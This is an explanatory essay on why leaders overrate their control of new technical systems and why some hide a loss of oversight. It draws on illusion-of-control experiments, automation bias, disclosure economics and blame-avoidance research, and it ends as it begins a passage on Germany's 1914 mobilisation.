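# Leaders' illusion of control over new technology, and why they conceal its loss

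## What the illusion of control is and how it has been measured

The illusion of control is the belief that one has more influence over an outcome than one does. The psychologist Ellen Langer made the term famous in 1975 with a paper on lotteries and other games of chance. The "door close" button in a lift is an everyday example. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer’s Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, imagine a person late for a meeting who knows that these buttons don't work in any lift on campus. They write that most people hammer on the button anyway. When the doors close by themselves a few seconds later, the passenger gets no sign that pressing it was useless.

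Heads of governments and companies can be in much the same position on a larger scale. They authorise technical systems they cannot observe directly, and they learn what those systems do from instruments and subordinates. Some have been wrong about how much control they had, and others have discovered that a system was acting outside their control but told the public otherwise.

### Control and oversight

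Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then achieve them reliably. In their account, this requires a working loop in which a person or organisation senses what is going on, decides what to do, intervenes, and senses again. It also requires enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate units whose goals agree well enough with those of the whole. Control is relative to a person and to a level, so a minister may keep control of a department's policy but not of what one of its depots does.

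Oversight is narrower than control and means the ability of those responsible for a system to learn what it is doing in time to correct it. It therefore depends on the sensing part of the loop and on a short enough delay. Oversight is lost when the system acts and those responsible cannot learn of it in time, whether or not they realise this. Writers on AI often conflate control and oversight. Chin and colleagues, for example, quote a definition in which "loss of control" means that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system.

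According to the same paper, sensing can fail because the signal is distorted or too coarse, the indicator lags behind events, or the sensor stops working. None of these faults stops the system itself, which may go on doing what its owners want for a long time, so a run of good results is poor evidence that anyone has oversight.

### Ignorance, mistaken confidence and concealment

Suppose the manager of a cold store reads the temperature of its rooms from a dial in her office, and the dial sticks at four degrees while the rooms grow warm. She has lost oversight from the moment it sticks. If she has not looked at the dial and has no view about the temperature, she is ignorant. If she reads four degrees and assures a customer that the meat is cold, she is mistakenly confident, and her statement is false but honest. If she has been into the rooms and felt the warm air but gives the same assurance,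 she is concealing what she knows. The customer hears the same words in the last two cases, so only evidence of what she knew when she spoke can distinguish mistaken confidence from concealment.

In a large organisation, these states can differ between people and change over time. A technician may learn of a loss of control on Monday, the manager on Thursday and the owner never, and one person can pass from ignorance through false confidence to concealment within a week. Concealment can also be temporary. Delayed disclosure means telling those affected, the authorities or the public some time after people inside the organisation know the facts. The need to check what happened can explain a delay of a few hours more easily than one of several months.

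Four questions help to sort one state from another, and they apply as well to a railway timetable in 1914 as to an AI agent (an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser) in 2026:

- What did the system do?
- Who knew, and when?
- What did they say, and to whom?
- What brought the truth out?

An account of what the system did establishes whether oversight failed. Dated records of who knew are the only sure way to tell an honest error from a lie, and comparing them with what the same people said at the time reveals concealment. How the truth came out indicates whether the organisation would have disclosed it unprompted. Concealments that were never exposed can't be studied, which limits what anyone can learn from history.

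The illusion of control is a form of mistaken confidence, which psychologists first studied using lottery tickets. A person who knows the truth might also keep quiet about it, but that is because of incentives.

### Langer's lottery and the attempts to repeat it

Langer sold one-dollar lottery tickets, printed with pictures of football players, to 53 office workers. Twenty-seven chose their own ticket, and the experimenter gave each of the other 26 a ticket matching one that a chooser had taken. Shortly before the draw, she offered to buy the tickets back and asked the owners to name their price. Clark and Wohl report that the choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96. The prize was the $53 raised by the sale, so every ticket had an expected value of one dollar, whoever had picked it.

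In another experiment in the same paper, some participants learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket over successive days, while others learned all three at once. Langer then offered both groups the chance to exchange their ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. In the first group, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% in the second. Langer argued that because choice, involvement, competition and familiarity matter in games of skill, people who encounter them in a game of chance act as if skill mattered there too.

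The asking price is an indirect measure of belief, though. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* that a worker who picked a favourite player may have liked the ticket more. The worker may also have feared regretting the sale if the ticket won. Either motive would raise the asking price even if the worker didn't believe the ticket was more likely to win.

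Other researchers struggled from early on to reproduce Langer's effects, including Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec, which used coin tosses and dice. In 1995 Kühberger and colleagues tried to replicate the ticket effect in four experiments. All four failed, and they concluded that the effect, if it existed, was "highly volatile". The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015), in *the illusion of the illusion of control*, quotes them at length and asks why he had believed the original so readily. His reasons were that the paper was well written, it had appeared in a famous collection, and its message seemed true. He still thinks the general phenomenon happens all the time, but he objects that the experiment mostly reminded readers of it when it should have explained it.

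Klusowski and colleagues ran the most thorough test, with 17 experiments and 10,825 participants, most of them workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small paid tasks). They fixed their main analyses in advance. In the first nine experiments, participants either chose or were given a lottery number, a colour on a roulette wheel or a chocolate. Choosing made no difference to how likely people thought they were to win, how much they bet or how much they expected to enjoy the chocolate. In one lottery, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of a possible 50.

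A null result can mean that the measure is too blunt, so the team tested theirs with two lotteries. In one, all six numbers had the same chance of winning, and choosers and non-choosers each bet 18 cents. In the other, the chances ran from 10% to 60%, so choosing really did help, and choosers bet 25 cents while non-choosers bet 20. The measure could therefore detect a sense of control when people really had control.

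An effect did appear when the researchers hid a prize in one of several identical boxes and asked for a probability. With three boxes, choosers gave their own box a 35.6% chance on average, and non-choosers gave theirs 32.1%. Klusowski and colleagues argue that this gap can arise without the choice changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose one person in five already believes the middle box has a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, while everyone else rates all three equally. If people can choose, the believers all take the middle box and report 50%, so the whole group averages 0.8 × 33.3 + 0.2 × 50, or about 36.7%. If boxes are assigned at random, the believers average (50 + 25 + 25)/3, or 33.3%, and so does the whole group. Choosing raises the average only because it lets the believers take the box they already favored, but the result can look like an illusion of control.

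To test this, the team asked some people for their estimates before they had a box. In the last experiment, 24% of them gave the boxes unequal odds, compared with 19% of those who had chosen a box and 36% of those who had received one at random. Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated that experiment with 3,064 participants in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* and found almost no difference between the three groups, at 20.7%, 22.0% and 22.2%. They used a statistical method that, unlike ordinary significance tests, can measure evidence for no effect, and found substantial support for the view that choosing has none. Superstition (agreement, for instance, that horoscopes are right too often for coincidence) and the severity of a person's gambling problems did predict unequal odds.

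Clark and Wohl accept that choosing alone changes very little, but they ask whether Langer's critics have attacked a straw man. Real lottery players choose birthdays because they already think those numbers are special. On this reading, choice is one of several things that can amplify a half-magical belief that the game involves more than chance. There is evidence for such beliefs outside the lottery experiments. When Ladouceur's group asked experienced gamblers to think aloud at a slot machine or roulette game, most of the thoughts they recorded were erroneous.

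Langer's ticket result has therefore held up badly as evidence that choosing gives people a sense of control. A minority of people do believe they can influence chance, but they seem to believe it before they choose. If the same is true outside games, a leader who signs an order was probably confident beforehand, rather than made confident by signing it.

### People who have real control

Langer and most of her successors gave participants no control at all, so any wrong estimate had to be too high. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, also examined situations in which people had some control. Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes their design, in which a mouse click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time and participants estimated how much control they had. People with little control overestimated it, and people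 with a great deal underestimated it. Gino and colleagues propose that both errors occur because people judge their level of control imperfectly, which moves their estimates towards the middle of the scale.

The 2011 paper's data call for caution because Francesca Gino handled all the data files, according to its third author, Don Moore, and there have been allegations of falsified data in other papers of hers, which she denies. Moore's statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a site created after those allegations, where Gino's collaborators record where the data in their joint papers came from. He adds that a direct replication of the second study has since "largely" reproduced the original results, which is reassuring for only that one of the three studies.

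If the model is right, the illusion of control is not due only to vanity. Even a modest company head will tend to overestimate his control over a new system when he has little control and poor information about it. Better information should reduce the error, which is a practical reason to care about oversight. The opposite mistake, in which someone believes a process is out of his hands when he could still stop it, can do just as much harm.

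### Traders and people with power

Two well-known studies are more relevant to people in charge. In *Trading on illusions* (2003), Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues gave 107 people who worked in trading a computer task designed to measure illusory control. According to a blog summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2014), the group came from four investment banks in London and consisted of 52 traders, 40 managers of traders and 15 senior managers. Those who showed more of the illusion received lower ratings from their managers and earned less in total.

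This is a correlation in one occupation. The illusion may have made people trade badly, or something else, such as inexperience, may have produced both the illusion and the low pay. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues conclude that the illusion does harm "at least in this context", a fair qualification because false control can do some good elsewhere. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air rich in carbon dioxide, which can bring on intense anxiety. Patients who had a dial that they believed could reduce the gas panicked less, although the dial did nothing. The false belief evidently calmed them, which is good for a patient, but an official calmed in the same way may fail to look for a fault.

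Nathanael Fast and colleagues reported in 2009 that power itself contributes to the illusion of control. In two experiments, they used an experience of power to put participants in a powerful frame of mind, and in another they assigned people the role of manager or subordinate. With both methods, people with power thought they had control over outcomes they could not influence. This perceived control helped explain effects that earlier researchers had attributed directly to power, such as optimism, higher self-esteem and a readiness to act. A fourth experiment ruled out good mood as the explanation.

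This would be the most useful finding for a study of leaders, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Laboratory studies often make people feel powerful by asking them to recall a time when they had power, and other laboratories have failed to replicate some results obtained this way. Lammers et al., a group that includes Adam Galinsky, one of Fast's co-authors in 2009, offer an explanation: the recall task's effects on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour depended on how easily a memory of power came to mind, which may differ between populations. Rinderknecht (2019), in *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power*, notes that workers on Mechanical Turk widely dislike the task, which is another reason to be careful with online samples. These doubts don't apply to the experiment with managers and subordinates, but a person who plays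 a manager in a laboratory is a poor substitute for one who has held high office for ten years.

### Automation bias

A leader's understanding of a technical system usually starts with a report the system generated. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in severe cases despite contrary evidence. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong instruction. The cold-store manager who trusts her stuck dial makes an error of omission.

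One of their examples is Jon McNeill, who was Tesla's president in 2016. In the weeks before that year's first fatal accident in the United States involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, McNeill tried the system in one of the company's cars. He praised it in an email and admitted, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". He had been busy with messages and calls, and he added that he knew this was not a recommended use. The system had seemed to perform almost without fault on that drive, which lulled him into taking his attention off the road even though he knew the rules. In the fatal accident, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

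Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that a little familiarity with a technology can produce overconfidence in it. In at least one study, drivers who first encountered a more capable automated system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. An organisation can also build such a bias into its procedures. Kahn and colleagues contrast the US Army, which leaned towards trusting the machine in using its Patriot missile system, with the US Navy, which leaned towards trusting the human operator in using its AEGIS combat system. In their AEGIS example, a bias against the automation did the harm, so distrust does not solve the problem.

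The bias probably grows as a report moves up an organisation. An operator who trusts the screen passes its reading to a supervisor, who then has the operator's endorsement as well as the reading. By the time it reaches the head of the organisation, several people have endorsed it, and perhaps none of them has checked it against anything but the screen.

### From the laboratory to the head of an organisation

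Nobody in the lottery experiments was running a government or a company, and most of the recent participants were online workers playing a single game of pure chance for small sums. A minister or chief executive has advisers, deals with systems that sometimes respond to orders, and may wait months to see a result. Clark and Wohl point out that skill affects the outcome in poker and sports betting, so players who overrate their skill are exaggerating a real influence. The cleanest experiments study people buying lottery tickets, although most leaders are more like poker players.

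Leaders are also a selected group, and the selection could favour people who are either more or less prone to the illusion. Among the traders, those least prone to it earned the most, so a bank that promotes on results might end up with fewer people who have it. But a trader finds out fairly soon whether a trade made money, while a head of government who authorises a system that may never be put to real use gets no such feedback. Confidence may also help a person reach high office.

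An average result also cannot show whether a particular person is under an illusion. In the experiments with hidden boxes, between 76% and 85% of participants rated their own box correctly, so it would be wrong to assume that a given president overrated his control because some participants did. But the research does support the view that an honest person who can see little of how a new system is working will quite often overrate his control of it. A false assurance from a leader is therefore not by itself a sign of bad faith.

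The experiments do not help determine when that presumption fails. Participants who misjudged their boxes had nothing to hide and nobody to answer to, and the researchers asked them what they believed. An official who tells a parliament that a system is under control has reasons to say so whether or not he believes it. Finding out whether he believed it requires memos, logs and testimony that show what information he had received by then.

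## Why leaders who know they have lost oversight may hide it

Economists have studied whether people disclose or hide bad news mostly by looking at sellers and company managers, who know more about a product or firm than buyers or investors do. They start from a result known as unravelling, which holds that hiding bad news is pointless because an alert audience treats silence as bad news. In practice, people often hide bad news and sometimes get away with it. In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye explained that they can do so when the audience is unsure whether they have any news to disclose. His explanation suits leaders of new technical systems, because outsiders seldom know how much those leaders know.

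### How silence gives bad news away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they can count them after the sale, so the seller can't get away with a false label. The seller can still leave the label blank or write something true but vague.

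If the label on a box of apples is blank, a buyer can infer that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. Similarly, "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers therefore assume the box holds the fewest apples the label allows, so the seller does best to print the true number.

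The same thing can happen in steps when many people have something to disclose. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, use the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose that at first only those with at least 3.8 report their grades. An employer will then assume that a silent student has a 2.9, halfway between 2.0 and 3.8. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to report their grades, and once they do, the average among the silent falls to 2.45. Everyone above 2.45 then reports too, and so on until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain by reporting.

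Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold any piece of data about his product but can't falsify it. The buyer suspects that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. If this held for governments, and parliament knew that a minister had received a report on a failing system, the minister would gain nothing by refusing to discuss it.

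Milgrom acknowledged that he had assumed a lot. In his model, the buyer can check both the product data and the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested making the amount of information the salesman holds random and unverifiable, but did not pursue the idea.

### Dye's reason why silence can work

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm later earns. In his model, a manager may have no news and can't prove it when that happens, so outsiders who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager is hiding something. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. When the test shows low quality, the seller keeps quiet, and the buyer can't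 tell this from an inconclusive result.

In a numerical version of the model, the true state of a system is x, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best). The leader learns x with probability q and otherwise learns nothing. If she knows x, she can reveal it truthfully or stay silent. She wants the public's estimate of x to be as high as possible.

Suppose informed leaders stay silent whenever x is below a threshold t. A share 1 − q of all leaders are silent because they know nothing, and the average state of their systems is ½. Another share, qt, are silent because they know something bad, and their average is t/2. The public can't separate the two groups, so it gives every silent leader the average of both:

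estimate after silence = [(1 − q) × ½ + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

At the threshold, a leader must do equally well by speaking and by staying silent. If silence earned an estimate above t, leaders with slightly better news would hide it too, and if it earned less, those with slightly worse news would speak. The estimate after silence must therefore equal t. Putting t on the left-hand side and multiplying out gives

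qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

The positive solution is t = [√(1−q) − (1−q)] / q. Since q equals (1 − √(1−q)) × (1 + √(1−q)), this simplifies to

t = √(1−q) / (1 + √(1−q))

The share of leaders who say nothing is √(1−q), and the share of those silent leaders who are hiding something is 1 − √(1−q).

| Chance that the leader is informed (q) | Silence threshold (t) | Leaders who stay silent | Silent leaders who are hiding something | All leaders who are hiding something |
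|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 9% |

If a leader knows that her system has failed completely (x = 0), but the public thinks she had only an even chance of finding out, she can keep its estimate of x at 0.41 by saying nothing. If the public thinks she was 99% likely to find out, its estimate after her silence is only 0.09. A leader therefore gains more from silence when monitoring is weak. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* reaches a related result: the more likely investors are to know whether a firm has received information, the lower the threshold below which the firm withholds it.

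In the last column, concealment rises as monitoring improves, peaks at a quarter of all leaders when q is 0.75, and then falls. It rises at first because a leader has to learn bad news before she can hide it. A company that installs better instruments may therefore conceal more than it did before, even though the public also learns more.

### Why a leader may choose not to look

The model alone gives leaders no reason to avoid finding things out. With q at 0.5, an uninformed leader gets the silence estimate of 0.41. A leader who looks in secret can reveal good results and hide bad ones, so she gets (1 + t²)/2 on average, or about 0.59.

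That changes if she already suspects trouble. Suppose engineers have told her enough to make her believe that x is below 0.4. She will want to keep quiet about whatever an investigation finds, so the option is worthless. An audit would also leave a dated report, which a court or inquiry could later use to show what she knew. If she faces any penalty for having known, she is better off not ordering the audit.

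Monitoring that outsiders can see gives a leader another reason to hide her loss of oversight. If she installs a widely publicised monitoring system and the public's estimate of q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the value of silence falls from 0.41 to 0.24. A leader who expects good results can accept that, since she intends to publish them anyway, but one who fears bad results loses much of the protection of silence before the system has recorded anything.

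Deliberate ignorance of this kind falls between ignorance and concealment. The leader does not know the state of the system, but she knows she has a reason to find out and has chosen not to. If she then tells the public that she has seen no evidence of a problem, her statement is literally true but misleading.

### Where the assumptions fail

In Dye's model, nobody lies. That assumption is reasonable for audited accounts but less so for a minister's assurance about a classified system, which parliament may be unable to check for decades. If a lie is unlikely to be discovered, a leader can tell one instead of staying silent. Grossman also considers products whose quality a seller cannot demonstrate. The seller can offer a warranty instead of proof, and buyers become suspicious of anyone who offers less than a full one. An official who promises to resign if the system turns out to have failed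 offers something similar, although officials rarely make such promises in precise terms.

The model also assumes that disclosure has no cost. Smith's notes describe another line of work, beginning with Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s, in which disclosure has a cost c. Some leaders then do better by staying silent, even if everybody knows they are informed. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and leaders below a threshold t stay silent, the average among them is t/2. A leader at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps everyone below 0.2 quiet. Smith thinks such costs explain silence better than Dye's account does in settings where managers clearly have the information. He considers Dye's model more suitable for cases such as clinical trials, where important results arrive at times that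 outsiders can't predict.

In Dye's model, the leader also cares only about what the audience thinks today, and nobody can discover what she has hidden. Real managers worry about lawsuits and their reputation for candour, which may be why they disclose bad news far more often than the model allows. Smith cites a 2020 paper in which Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma could not use voluntary disclosure models to explain the frequency of bad-news forecasts.

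The worked example also simplifies by giving the leader a single decision, when a leader can usually wait and see what others reveal. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2010) models firms that choose when to disclose information. In the model, bad news about the market can prompt firms to release their own information at once, while good market news slows them down, so negative announcements tend to cluster. A company that admits to a fault shortly after a competitor does may therefore have known about it for some time.

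### Evidence from company managers

Researchers usually can't observe what managers withhold, so they have to infer it. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, compared how strongly share prices react to good and bad news. They reasoned that if managers leak good news as it arrives but hold back bad news until it passes some threshold, investors will already know most of the good news when it is announced and will be more surprised by the bad. For example, four pieces of good news, each worth 1% of the share price, would raise the price by about 1% at a time if leaked separately, while four equally large pieces of bad news released together would lower it by about 4% at once.

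The reactions fitted this prediction, and Kothari and colleagues conclude that managers on average delay bad news. Their evidence is indirect, since investors might react more strongly to bad news for other reasons, such as fear that worse will follow. Mian and Su (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, say that earlier studies conflict over whether managers generally withhold bad news. They used short interest, the number of shares that investors have borrowed and sold in the hope that the price will fall, to estimate how much bad news managers held privately. Managers disclosed less of their bad news when this estimate was higher.

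Cyberattacks allow a more direct test because companies often reveal later when they learned of an attack. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, collected 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company announced the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47, outsiders discovered an attack that the company had known about for at least two days and had not disclosed. After outsiders discovered the other 86, the companies described them as immaterial or did not comment.

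In the month after a company disclosed an attack, its share price fell by an average of 0.72% relative to the market. If the company had withheld the attack, the average fall in the month after its discovery was 3.56%. Over the first three days, the falls were 0.33% and 1.47%. Among companies that had kept quiet for at least 14 days, the monthly fall was 4.83%.

Amir and colleagues used Dye's model to estimate when managers disclose an attack. They assumed that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and a threshold, the largest loss managers will disclose. The threshold is therefore twice the average disclosed loss, or 1.44%. The expected loss from staying silent is the average withheld loss, 3.56%, multiplied by the probability that investors already assign to a hidden attack. This equals the threshold when the probability is 1.44/3.56, or about 40%. On this estimate, managers admit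 to an attack only when investors already think there is a 40% chance of one.

The 40% figure is less exact than it looks. The 0.72% fall after disclosed attacks was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fall after a withheld attack reflects both the damage from the attack and investors' annoyance at the concealment, and the researchers acknowledge that this would make their estimate too low. The 47 cases could also be worse than the typical attack that a company hides, because outsiders may be more likely to discover large attacks, for example when criminals start using stolen cards.

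Measures that don't depend on share prices give weak support to the same conclusion. On a ten-point index of severity, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32. Only 32 companies published their own estimates of the damage, which averaged 1.81% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It seems likely that companies hide their worse attacks, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

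The companies that withheld news of attacks also had fewer outsiders watching them, with an average of 9.9 stock analysts following them, compared with 14.1 for those that disclosed. That fits the idea that companies risk less by staying silent when monitoring is weak. But the withholding companies were also smaller, and analyst coverage no longer predicted disclosure significantly once the researchers adjusted for size and other characteristics. Weaknesses that companies had reported in their financial controls were a more reliable predictor in most of these tests. Withholding companies had reported an average of 0.66 such weaknesses in the previous five years, compared with 0.08 for disclosing companies.

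George Mason University's *Nothing to see here* (2025), an article about research by Shen and her co-authors, reports that companies monitored more closely by short sellers, analysts and long-term institutional investors disclosed bad news faster. Managers may see no point in hiding news that is getting out anyway. Here, too, the cause could run the other way, since analysts may prefer to follow companies that talk to them.

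In *How often do managers withhold information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic fitted a model of this kind to annual earnings forecasts. They estimate that obstacles to disclosure, such as having no information, affect managers 35% of the time. They also estimate that informed managers withhold what they know 17% of the time, and that 24% of silent managers have information. If q were 0.65, informed leaders in the simple example above would stay silent 37% of the time. Managers therefore appear to withhold information about half as often as Dye's basic logic suggests, at least about earnings, which they know the market will eventually see.

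Leaders may disclose less when their firm is close to failure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of Disclosing News in Distressed Organizations* (2022), in which the researchers summarize their own paper, reports that managers issue fewer earnings forecasts as financial distress deepens. The researchers suggest that a manager who expects to lose her job anyway has little to fear from later penalties. If stakeholders believe the whole industry is in trouble, they may not blame her at all. A politician near the end of a term could reason the same way.

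### Blame avoidance in politics

Politicians have less balanced incentives than company managers, whom share prices give a reason to care about good and bad news alike. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than winning credit for popular ones, because voters notice losses more than gains. A minister may get no thanks if her department runs a system well for ten years, but one public failure can end her career.

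Weaver listed several ways politicians can deal with a potentially damaging issue. They can keep it off the agenda, pass the decision to someone else, find a scapegoat, or spend more money on a failing policy to avoid admitting a mistake. They can also agree on a common position with colleagues, since it is harder for voters to punish everyone at once. Only keeping the issue off the agenda necessarily requires secrecy, but the other strategies are easier if nobody outside knows exactly what happened.

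In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood treats blame as a combination of perceived avoidable harm and perceived responsibility for it, so an official can try to reduce either one. Officials using presentational strategies rely on excuses, spin or silence. Those using agency strategies move responsibility to contractors, independent bodies or subordinates before anything goes wrong. Those using policy strategies choose procedures that are easy to defend, such as following a protocol to the letter, whether or not they work best.

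Agency strategies matter most for oversight. A minister who hands a system to a contractor has somebody to blame, but she also puts another organisation between herself and the people who know how it is performing. She can then say truthfully that nobody told her. In Dye's terms, she has publicly lowered q, the probability that she is informed, which makes her silence more believable. She may have hired the contractor for ordinary reasons, such as cost, so the arrangement doesn't reveal her motive.

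Blame avoidance also helps explain why a leader may keep hiding a problem when doing so is no longer worthwhile. If she gave a false assurance in good faith in January and learned the truth in March, disclosing it means admitting both the problem and her earlier mistake. By June, she must also explain her three months of silence. Each delay adds to the blame she would face, but waiting may still seem safer to her than speaking today.

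### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a very different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A failed rubber seal in one of the booster rockets caused the accident. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching in cold weather. Their managers overruled them after a long teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and the senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute.

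Vaughan came to think that the organisation's divisions and routines had kept knowledge from its leaders without anyone meaning to hide it, which she called structural secrecy. She had expected to find misconduct, but did not conclude that middle managers under pressure to launch had covered up the problem. Specialists understood their own component and little of the rest. Each level of review passed a shorter summary to the one above, and these summaries left out the qualifications engineers had attached when they classified an issue as an acceptable risk. Officials at the top received many documents but could not tell from them that the engineers were worried about the seals.

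Most warnings can fail to reach a leader even when nobody in the organisation is dishonest. Suppose a warning has to pass through four levels, and each passes it on 80% of the time. If the levels act independently, the warning reaches the top only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

If structural secrecy is the explanation, leaders aren't hiding a loss of oversight, because the information never reaches them. This competes with Dye's explanation in any single case, but across many organisations the two support each other. Dye's model needs some leaders to be truly ignorant, and structural secrecy is a plausible reason why they are. Because structural secrecy is common, a leader who does know can be mistaken for one who doesn't.

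It can also be hard to tell structural secrecy from concealment lower in the organisation. A middle manager may cut a warning from a summary because the template has room for only three items, or because the warning would make her look bad. The head of the organisation doesn't learn of the warning in either case, but only in the second has the manager hidden it from her superiors, as Dye's manager hides bad news from investors.

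### Honest reasons for delay

An organisation that knows something has gone wrong may have good reasons to wait before announcing it. Early reports are often mistaken, and a company that announces the wrong cause may lead its customers to take the wrong precautions. Amir and colleagues accept that a company may need a few days to assess and repair a breach. Sony briefly delayed announcing a breach of 77 million PlayStation Network accounts in 2011, saying that it was repairing security weaknesses.

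Amir and colleagues are more sceptical about longer delays. Target, the American retailer, suffered a breach of 40 million customers' payment cards in November 2013 and disclosed it three weeks later, after others had found out. Target's statement mentioned a thorough investigation but did not directly cite system repairs as a reason for the delay. An enforcement agency can ask a company to keep quiet while it investigates, but Amir and colleagues found no such request in any of their withheld cases.

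Security gives governments a stronger reason to hide the loss. A defence ministry that announces it has lost contact with part of its early-warning network tells an enemy when to attack. But the ministry can usually inform a cabinet committee or a closed session of parliament without alerting the enemy, so hiding the loss from people who could safely know needs a separate justification.

Officials also worry about causing panic, sometimes with good reason. A regulator who announces that a bank is in trouble may start a run that makes it fail. But sociologists who study disasters have generally found that mass panic is rare, and people who learn of a danger early have more time to protect themselves. Fear of panic is also a convenient reason for a leader to stay silent, because it makes her silence look like concern for others. This reason is more persuasive if she has used the delay to prepare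 advice or protective measures for the people at risk.

### Evidence that can distinguish the explanations

Each of these explanations would leave different traces in an organisation's records.

| Explanation | Records that support it | Records that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic silence | The leader received the bad news and disclosed good news from the same period | The leader told regulators promptly, or withheld favourable results as well |
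| Blame avoidance | Early drafts and meetings dwell on who will take responsibility | The leader approved a disclosure that exposed her own mistake |
| Choosing not to look | The leader turned down an audit after hearing a specific warning | She ordered an investigation and asked for its results |
| Structural secrecy | Routine rules stopped warnings at a lower level and stopped good news there too | A warning reached the leader, or a subordinate removed it to protect someone |
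| Honest delay | Records from the time give the reason, and the delay ended when the reason did | The reason first appears after outsiders have exposed the problem |

Comparing how good and bad news travelled is especially helpful for telling concealment from poor reporting. A badly designed reporting system should lose favourable and unfavourable details at similar rates, whereas a person with something to hide will mainly hold back the unfavourable ones. If a chief executive heard within an hour that a test had succeeded but did not hear for a month that another had failed, the company's structure is unlikely to explain the difference.

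Private actions can reveal knowledge that official records omit. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading around cyberattacks that companies had withheld. Managers were less likely to trade before disclosing an attack when state law clearly required them to report it. If a manager sells shares after a breach but before its announcement, the sale is a reason to doubt any claim that she knew nothing about the breach, though she may have planned the sale months earlier. Government officials rarely leave evidence of this kind, but they may change their travel plans, move files or hire a lawyer.

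Written records are limited evidence of what a leader knew, too. An email in her inbox proves that someone sent it, but she may never have read it. Careful people also deliver the worst news in person, so a lack of records may mean that the leader knew very little or that her staff avoided writing things down. Testimony from the people who briefed her can help to establish what she knew, but they may be trying to avoid blame themselves.

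## July 1914: mobilisation by railway timetable

When Germany mobilised its army on 1 August 1914, its generals had not fully explained their war plan to the two men who had to authorise it, Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. Both knew that mobilisation would probably mean war with France as well as Russia, but neither seems to have known until very late that it committed the army to attacking a Belgian city within days. When the Kaiser tried that evening to send the army east instead of west, the chief of the General Staff told him it was impossible.

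The crisis began on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, with German support, declared war on Serbia a month later. Russia backed Serbia and was allied with France, so a war in the Balkans could bring in every great power on the continent.

### A plan fixed months ahead

During mobilisation, reservists first reported to depots to collect their uniforms and rifles, and the completed units then travelled to the frontier. A telegram from the capital could start the process across the country on the same day, and it needed to contain little more than a date because the depots already had their instructions. Railways could then move an army in days if planners had worked out beforehand which train would use which track.

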